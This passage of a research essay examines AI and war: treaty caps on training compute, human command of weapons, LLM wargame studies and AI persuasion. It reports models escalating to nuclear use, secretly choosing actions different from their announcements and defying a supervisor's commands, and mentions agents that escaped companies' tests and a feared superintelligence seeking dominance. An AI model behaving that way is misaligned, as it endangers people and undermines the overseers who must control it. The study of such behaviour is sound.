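The most detailed proposal for limiting frontier training is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. They fear that superintelligence would kill everyone, and their main aim is to prevent that rather than war. They want to stop development until scientists can make superintelligence safe, which might take decades.

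One proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only listed techniques. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover training runs as large as some already completed. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. An international body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

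Within 120 days, governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and could each veto its decisions. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the forbidden work by other means.

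Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and could expose sensitive information. They also say the political will does not yet exist, so they propose starting with confidence-building measures. The cap could help prevent war mainly by ruling out a sudden leap in power, the kind of change that Fearon and Powell consider so dangerous. But armies could still use existing AI, and states could still go to war for other reasons.

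### How much warning a limit would give

A treaty works only if a country that breaks it would need longer to build a dangerous model than the other members need to respond. In their draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same efficiency, 16,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ in a week. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model requires 10²⁶. A country that expelled the inspectors and took over a data centre with 16,000 H100s would need ten weeks to train it. If its rivals took two weeks to be sure what was happening and six to agree on a response, they would have two weeks left to act.

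The country would need longer if it had to build the data centre first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest frontier facility so far took four months to build. Ten weeks of training would bring the total to more than six months. But better algorithms shorten the training. If the operations needed fell by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the ten-week run would take about eight days after two years.

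Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using AI, and they count it as a benefit that chips gathered in a few known places are easier to disable if a member cheats. But a government that expected its rival to attack would see those places as targets.

### How the agreement would end

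Governments might be more willing to accept limits if they knew when they could lift them. Finke examined earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most had time limits or let members withdraw.

He considers several conditions for relaxing a cap on computing power. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the waiting time preparing for a rush. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might reject its verdict. A run of years without serious AI accidents would be weak evidence of safety, because the banned systems might behave differently from the permitted ones. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also cause an accident.

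Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let the treaty end. A member could leave earlier under extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the four-month building time, so that members could respond if a country outside the treaty started catching up.

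An easy exit makes a treaty safer to join, but it also makes the limit less reassuring. A member could give notice, keep its chips ready for the four-month wait, and begin a banned training run the next day. Rivals would at least have some warning, though they would probably spend those months preparing to race too. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

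### Would China cheat, and could anyone stop it?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could amplify a state's power. The more AI amplifies that power, the more a state would gain by cheating on a treaty successfully. American critics of such treaties worry that China would cheat while democracies complied, because journalists, courts and opposition politicians make it harder to keep a project secret in the United States. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a precedent for the cheating they fear.

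Supporters reply that the draft does not require trust. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every medium-sized run, and each government would keep spying. China would have its own reasons for suspicion, since the United States has far more chips to hide. This is a good answer if the monitors work, but until they do, verification would depend heavily on people willing to talk, and a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by talking than an American one.

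Hidden chips are a more immediate problem. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 16 weeks on 10,000 H100s. Those chips would provide only about 1.5% of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, and they might draw about 15 megawatts, which a large factory could disguise. Scher and colleagues propose looking for existing chips through sales records, power use, informants and surprise inspections. These methods might find most of the chips, but a treaty with a strict cap fails if even a small fraction stays hidden. A looser cap leaves more room for error but also permits more powerful AI.

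Better algorithms would weaken even a cap that everyone obeyed. Steady progress gives governments time to lower the limit, but a single invention can come too suddenly for them to respond. The transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But researchers can work out an idea on paper and test it on a few chips that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Policing research would be much harder than counting server racks, and it would restrict ordinary scientists as well as people trying to break the rules. Scher and colleagues dislike the restriction but see no way to make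 the cap last without it.

Enforcing the treaty could cause a war. If China or the United States broke it, sanctions might not work within ten weeks, and an attack on its data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that sabotage would be risky too, because each country is likely to misjudge the other's projects.

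Inspectors would reduce that danger by giving both governments better information than spies alone. But their findings could also give an attacker a justification, as the finding against Iran did in June 2025. A treaty is therefore safest if inspectors can detect small violations early, when an explanation or a shutdown can still settle the matter, and most dangerous if breakout takes only weeks and the evidence is ambiguous.

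### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are still far from such a treaty. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The difference may only be wording, but talks about superintelligence could lead to a training cap, while talks about AI in general could just as easily turn to trade and chip exports.

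Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build, but the incident channel could be useful soon. If an AI agent like those that escaped from American companies' tests got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt call could prevent retaliation.

For that to work, the governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, who may call, how quickly the other side must answer and how much it must disclose. They would also need to take each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The next exchange in the AI dialogue was due by November 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place.

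Elias Carayannis and John Draper think that limits on AI are not enough while states still treat war as normal. In *Optimising Peace Through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2022), they propose pairing a convention on cyberweapons and AI with a general treaty to end and prevent wars. They fear that a state would use superintelligence to dominate the world, or that the superintelligence would fight for its own dominance. Their proposal addresses disputes between states, which a cap on AI training would not resolve. But states have already renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact and restricted it in the UN Charter, yet wars have continued. A peace treaty would also be harder to verify than a limit on AI, because inspectors can count chips but have no comparable way to check whether a government intends to keep the peace.

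## Does keeping humans in command of military AI make war less likely?

A cap on training would leave armies free to use the AI they already have. People who fear that machines will start or widen a war therefore often ask for the simpler safeguard of requiring a person to decide whether to use force. Governments accept this more readily than a limit on chips because they don't have to give up any technology. But they can mean very different things by it, and it helps to prevent a war only if the person has time to stop one and wants to.

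### Three degrees of command

Under the strictest version of human control, a weapon may find and track a target but can't fire until a person approves the attack. A looser version lets the weapon attack by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. In the loosest, a commander only sets the mission, such as destroying any radar that switches on in a given valley during the next six hours, and the weapon finds and attacks targets by itself. Soldiers describe these three versions as having a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, respectively.

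Since at least the 1980s, warships have had a supervised automatic mode for shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot, Paul Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out that American officers often talk of keeping humans in the loop, although official policy does not require it. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could describe any of the three degrees.

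The degrees of human control also overlap more than their names suggest. If a swarm of drones attacks one target every two seconds, and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice that it is hitting the wrong vehicles and press stop, the swarm will have made 15 attacks by then. An officer who has to approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is enough time to look at a photograph but not to find out who lives next door. A commander who spends a day choosing a small area and a short time limit for an autonomous weapon may exercise more judgement than that officer does.

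### War at the speed of the stock market

The main argument that human command prevents wars is that machines could escalate a crisis before anyone understood what was happening. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash on the American stock market.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that in the next 20. Staff of the two American market regulators later traced the crash to a program that was selling $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts for an investment fund. The program was set to sell faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and began passing them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding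 only about 200 more. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Each program had followed its instructions, but their interaction caused the crash. No owner could have discovered this by testing its own program alone. This problem is worse for an army, because it cannot test its weapons against the enemy's secret software.

If two rival navies both patrolled a strait with armed drones, one navy's drones might respond to a close approach by jamming the intruder's signals, and the other's might treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire. Missile defences on both sides might then fire too. Within a minute or two, each government could have lost ships without knowing who began the fighting. The two frightened governments would then have to decide whether to fight a full war, which the machines would not have started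 by themselves.

Stock exchanges had a way to stop the crash, and afterwards they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. A ship's sinking can't be reversed, and Scharre told Rodriguez that he saw no good equivalent of a market's circuit breaker in war, where neither side can call a timeout. But people have more time with physical weapons than the comparison with trading implies, because ships take hours to cross a strait and drones run out of fuel. Cyber operations come much closer to the speed of trading, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there. He thinks the change will take decades on the battlefield.

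A rule that people must approve every attack would slow such a crisis, if both sides kept it. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary whom Scharre quotes, asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made faster but bad decisions. A navy that waits for an officer's approval could lose its ships to one that does not. A narrower rule would be easier to keep. It would let machines shoot down incoming missiles by themselves but require a person to order any attack on a ship, a base or a city. Each side could then defend itself at full speed without automatically widening the fight.

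### What Petrov added

Supporters of human command often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile alarm in September 1983. Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov had what he called a "funny feeling", and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had detected nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

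Petrov could ask whether the attack made sense. A computer might have reached the same conclusion as he did if its designers had anticipated the situation, but it would have had no examples to learn from. As Scharre says, nobody knows what the data from a surprise nuclear attack would look like, so nobody can test whether an AI system would recognise one.

The story does not show that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. Petrov was an engineer, unlike his colleagues, who were professional soldiers. He later said that they would have followed procedure and passed the warning on. If he was right, the safeguard depended on who was on duty that night.

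Five years later, people made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, detected an aircraft taking off from Iran. The ship's computer system correctly showed it climbing, but members of the crew, under pressure, reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain ordered them to fire. The aircraft was an airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

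People can also trust a machine too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the army had trained its operators to trust the system's software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly too suspicious of it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew the most came closest to a sensible balance.

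How much safety a person adds depends heavily on how often they reject false alarms. Suppose a warning system produces two false alarms a year. If officers reject 95% of them, one will get past them every ten years on average. If they have learned to trust the system and reject only half, one will get past them every year on average. A more accurate system would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also give officers less practice at spotting them and more reason to believe the next one.

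### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to see how AI systems might behave in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which copies of the same model ran eight imaginary nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, ten times each, and scored every action from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

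All five models escalated at the beginning, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount later. Even in the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. All the models also tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. The figure was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, whose reasoning before one strike ended with "We have it! Let's use it." OpenAI had not trained this version of GPT-4 to follow instructions or avoid harm.

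Those models are several generations old, but a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones (cited in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Better reasoning did not reduce this behaviour, and some nuclear strikes violated a supervisor's commands.

None of this shows that people would have done better. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, giving the same wargame to language models and to 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The players advised an American president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, they set the rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and in the second move the players chose a response.

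Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The researchers also had the models invent discussions among team members, who hardly ever disagreed. Describing all the team members as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. A general who asked such a model how a cautious or a reckless enemy would react might therefore get much the same answer for both.

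The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other, and copies of themselves, in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes an accident made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model knew this was unintended.

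In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

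GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice but never chose it. Both times it picked a lower level, and the accident rule raised that to all-out war. In one case it had just described its strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets in the disputed area. Gemini's single all-out attack was deliberate. No model in any game chose any of the eight options that involved making a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

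Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games but in every game with a time limit, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. An officer who had tested it only in open-ended games would have considered it cautious, then received much more aggressive advice in a crisis with an ultimatum.

Payne's rules may explain part of the escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme its action was, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would usually have lost territory. Escalation also destroyed forces on both sides, but the destruction was simulated, so no one had to live with it. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and he had no human players for comparison.

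How a question is framed can also affect whether a model answers it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game, and an operator might use either framing.

The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often an AI system would start a real nuclear war, but much better evidence that a deadline or the wording of a request can change its behaviour. That is a good reason not to give it authority over weapons. Payne says that nobody proposes to let a language model decide on nuclear war. A more likely danger is that people keep formal authority but follow the machine's advice without much thought, which Rivera and colleagues warn would leave the machine effectively in charge.

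### Why better predictions need more judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI will make people more important in war. In their account, a commander making a decision needs data, uses it to predict what is happening or will happen, judges which outcomes matter and how much, and then acts. AI makes prediction easier. When one part of a decision becomes easier, people do more of it, and so they need more of the other parts.

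An AI system may estimate an 80% chance that a building is an enemy headquarters. It cannot determine how many civilian deaths would be acceptable if the estimate is right, or how a mistaken strike would affect peace talks. If it produces a thousand such estimates a day instead of ten, someone has to settle those questions a thousand times, or write a rule in advance that covers them all.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation to work where data are good and the goal is clear, as in routine supply work. Where the data are good but the goal is disputed, machines can inform the people who decide. War often provides neither good data nor clear goals, because enemies hide, lie and change their methods. The Soviet Union had a problem with bad data in the 1980s, when it built a computer system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack. Scharre told Rodriguez that the KGB judged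 its agents by how much information they sent in, so the agents filled the system with worthless reports.

Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore doubt that AI will bring fast robotic wars, and expect confusion and friction instead. They make a strong case about what armies need, but armies do not always act on those needs. A commander who is short of time may replace judgement with a crude rule, then learn from the results what the rule missed.

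### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have twice endorsed human command. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning to give up that control, so the promise required little of them. It did not cover the systems that warn a president of an attack or recommend a response, and it included no way to verify compliance.

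The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026 sounds much broader, but its scope is unclear. After the two met in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it in a television interview on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version could apply to every shot, while the second would allow a general to launch 10,000 autonomous drones, because a human would have been involved in starting the operation. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement, so outsiders cannot check which version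 Xi accepted.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He added that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. But he conceded that there were still no concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war.

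The promise may even make accidental attacks more dangerous. If both governments insist that a person is behind every attack, a government whose drone fires by mistake will struggle to convince the other that nobody ordered it. The new channel for AI incidents would then matter more than the promise.

Most other governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations on one. The formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 agreement that also bans blinding lasers, and any member can block a decision there. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, A News reports. Members instead gave a group of government experts two more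 years to develop an instrument and asked them to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

Supporters of binding rules point out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. That person cannot properly judge whether an attack will spare civilians, as the law requires, and it may be unclear who should answer for a mistake. The UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals will get such weapons unless states prohibit them.

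Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so new obligations are unnecessary. In earlier rounds of talks, American officials argued that more precise machines could save civilians and that a ban might prevent this. The United States and Russia were reportedly among the military powers that resisted an immediate mandate to negotiate. They also have a practical reason for caution, since a rival could remove human control from its weapons with a software update.

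Supporters could take the talks to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might then stay out, as they did with the landmine treaty. Most arguments on both sides concern how armies fight, but a treaty would do most to prevent war if it covered places where rivals' armed machines meet in peacetime, such as disputed seas and borders.

### A company's limits on an army

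Companies that sell AI to armies can also insist on human command, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. It was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its Claude models for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions. The Pentagon answered that a private company should not constrain military action.

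Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a law meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that the label shut the company out of certain military contracts and that no American company had publicly received it before. Anthropic sued in March, claiming the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety. The government said it was responding to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, and that Anthropic's restrictions might disable military systems during an operation.

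Anthropic and the Pentagon have each won a court ruling. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and blocked it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the contract allowed, though the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

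Anthropic's victory in California gave it no control over what the military does, because Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A company's limits on military use therefore last only as long as the military needs that company's model more than it objects to the limits. If every leading developer insisted on the same terms, the military would have less choice, but it could still use an open-weight model.

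The government's objection also has some merit. An army that depends on software its supplier can change does not fully control its weapons, and the supplier is unelected. Anthropic can answer that it knows better than its customers how its models fail. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to listen to the company about reliability, but a weaker reason to let it decide which military operations are acceptable.

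Neither restriction concerned whether the United States should go to war. The armed forces kept using Claude in support of the bombing of Iran while the two sides argued in court, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### Wars that people choose

Human command protects against accidental war more than against other kinds, but accidental wars are hard to find in the historical record. The historian Michael Howard wrote in 1983 that he had yet to find a single case. Wars have followed from misjudgements, but someone considered the situation, however badly, and gave the order. This record is only partly reassuring because it comes from a time when machines could not fire on each other without people. Even a small reduction in the likelihood of accidental war between nuclear powers is also worth a great deal, because such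 a war would be so destructive.

But the person in command may want to fight. In Lamparth and colleagues' wargame, even teams of human experts that had begun by calming the crisis turned to aggressive options 65% of the time after the AI weapon misfired. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it correctly calculates that waiting would be worse, so an officer who checks the calculation will confirm it. Weapons under full human command can also make war easier to choose. A president who personally approves every strike by an unmanned force doesn't risk losing pilots.

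Putin massed troops for months before ordering them into Ukraine in February 2022. In the war with Iran, the American commander said that people made the final decision on every target. People had also decided to attack Iran on 28 February, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have stopped them.

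## Could control of AI change the minds in which wars begin?

If people choose most wars, preventing them means changing what those people want or believe. UNESCO's founders hoped to do this with schools, books and ideas. AI systems can talk individually with millions of people at once, so whoever controls these systems may be able to change minds faster than any school, towards peace or war.

### Leaders and publics

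Only a few people decide to start a war, although UNESCO's founders blamed war on the ignorance of whole peoples. In 1946, while on trial at Nuremberg, Hermann Göring told the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert that ordinary people never want war. He said leaders can always win them over by telling them the country is under attack and calling pacifists unpatriotic. If he was right, leaders create most of the public support for a war after they have decided to start it.

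Leaders still depend on the public for soldiers and taxes, and in a democracy for votes. The public can also push a reluctant leader towards war. President McKinley hoped to avoid fighting Spain in 1898, but the pressure on him grew after an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour. AI could therefore affect whether a war starts by changing what a leader believes, or by making the public easier or harder to rouse. Researchers know much more about the public than about leaders, because few leaders take part in experiments.

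### Hate radio in Rwanda

The best-known measurement of propaganda's effect on violence comes from Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority led the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority between April and July 1994. A popular radio station, RTLM, called Tutsis cockroaches, urged Hutus to exterminate them and described this as self-defence. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how many people joined the violence because of the station.

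People who already hated Tutsis may have chosen to listen to RTLM, so rather than compare listeners with non-listeners, he used Rwanda's hills, which blocked the signal from the station's two transmitters in some villages but not in others nearby. Whether a hill blocked the signal should have had nothing to do with how villagers felt about Tutsis. He predicted reception with mapping software and compared 1,065 villages with others in the same district, allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted.

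Villages with full RTLM reception had 62 to 69% more people prosecuted than villages with none. Most villages had poor reception, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of all participants, or some 51,000 people, to the station. He attributes 6,000 members of organised militias to reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in nearby villages, which suggests that listeners recruited their neighbours. Reception of the much less extreme state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, made no measurable difference, which suggests that the effect came from RTLM's message rather than from radio itself.

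In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus thinks radio mattered less than people assume. In a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, none named it as their main reason for taking part, and about 85% of those who answered said it had not led them to join. Most had joined after a local official or a group of violent men approached them in person. Prisoners may lie, but blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse. Straus also points out that most of the killing took place in April, while the most extreme broadcasts on record date mainly from mid-May onwards. He accepts that the station prompted some attacks, especially around the capital, and strengthened local extremists by showing that the authorities supported them.

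Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception differs from listening, since Rwandans listened in bars and at neighbours' houses, and probably carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. He also found that Yanagizawa-Drott's model predicted the violence no better with radio reception than without it. Danning worked for an American free-speech group with an interest in the question. His point about listening is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily support his conclusion. If people in villages without a signal heard the station elsewhere, comparing villages by reception would usually understate its effect. A cause of a tenth of the violence may also be too weak to improve the model's predictions noticeably.

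The findings conflict less than they seem to. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 90% of participation to causes other than the broadcasts, and he and Straus both describe broadcasts that reached some local leaders, who then recruited people in person. Rwanda was also in a civil war, its president had just been assassinated, and Hutus who refused to take part risked being killed. A comparison of villages that all faced these conditions cannot show what the same broadcasts would have done in a calm country.

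Studies of other countries suggest that the audience matters as much as the message. According to Danning's summary, Nazi radio led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a history of anti-Semitism but fewer where anti-Semitism had been low. He also cites a study which found that, after the war between Serbs and Croats, people in Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian radio were more likely to support extreme nationalist parties. This challenges the thinking of UNESCO's founders, because Croats who heard more from their former enemies became more hostile.

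### What AI does to opinion

Unlike a radio station, a chatbot can answer a person's doubts. This makes it a little more like the neighbours who recruited people in Rwanda, although it can't bring a group of armed men to the door.

In June 2026, researchers from Oxford, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere released the largest comparison so far of AI and skilled human persuaders, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI or a person, and nobody told them which.

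The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters lost again. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person.

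The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, but only 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus that they could donate to a children's charity. The AI raised donations by 21p on average, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7p.

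Most of the effect then faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Repeated conversations might have a longer-lasting effect, but the study did not test them.

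This pattern may suit war better than peace. Reconciliation requires attitudes that last for years, while a government that wants volunteers or a vote for war needs people to be angry for only a few weeks.

### A machine that finds common ground

AI can also help people agree with each other instead of with whoever runs the system. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this on 5,734 people in Britain. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who believed that people can reach agreement if they argue rationally under fair conditions.

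In a typical session, five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible statements for the group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the top statements. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

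Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a diplomat. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but groups whose members only exchanged opinions were not. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after each session, so it is unclear whether the agreement lasted.

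A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reports that after members criticised a draft, the machine gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would give them. That could protect a minority, but the majority might call it bias. The essay also warns that people may not trust a result if they cannot see how the model reached it.

Neither the persuasion experiments nor the mediation experiments tested hostility between states at war. The participants lived in one country at peace, and Tessler and colleagues had screened out questions likely to provoke offensive remarks. A 2025 study by Andrew Konya and colleagues came closer. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they used language models to help consult about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The process produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side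 supported. That is remarkable during a war, but the participants were already working for peace, and the study did not include the people who most needed persuading.

### Translation and false beliefs

Better translation might prevent some quarrels. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed a treaty whose Italian version required Ethiopia to deal with other powers through Italy, while the Amharic version only allowed it to. Italy claimed Ethiopia as a protectorate, Emperor Menelik refused, and the two countries were at war by 1895. A modern translation system could have revealed the difference before anyone signed, but Italy would still have wanted a colony.

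AI might also correct false beliefs about an enemy. In a 2022 study of 4,741 Americans, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans each greatly overestimated the other side's support for political violence. After people saw the true figures, their own support for violence fell by about a third in one experiment. In another, it was still measurably lower about a month later. A chatbot could deliver such corrections to millions of people and answer their objections.

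Correcting a belief this way works when the belief is false and somebody can prove it. Pollsters can survey Republicans about what they think, but not an enemy's general staff, which has good reason to hide its plans and strength. If the enemy does intend to attack, accurate information will make people more afraid.

Leaders are also harder to correct than voters. Early in 2003 Saddam Hussein still doubted that American forces would go all the way to Baghdad, and his officials had learned not to bring him bad news. An AI adviser might have given him a better estimate if he had wanted one, but the officials who chose its data would still have been afraid to let bad news reach him.

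### Warnings that nobody uses

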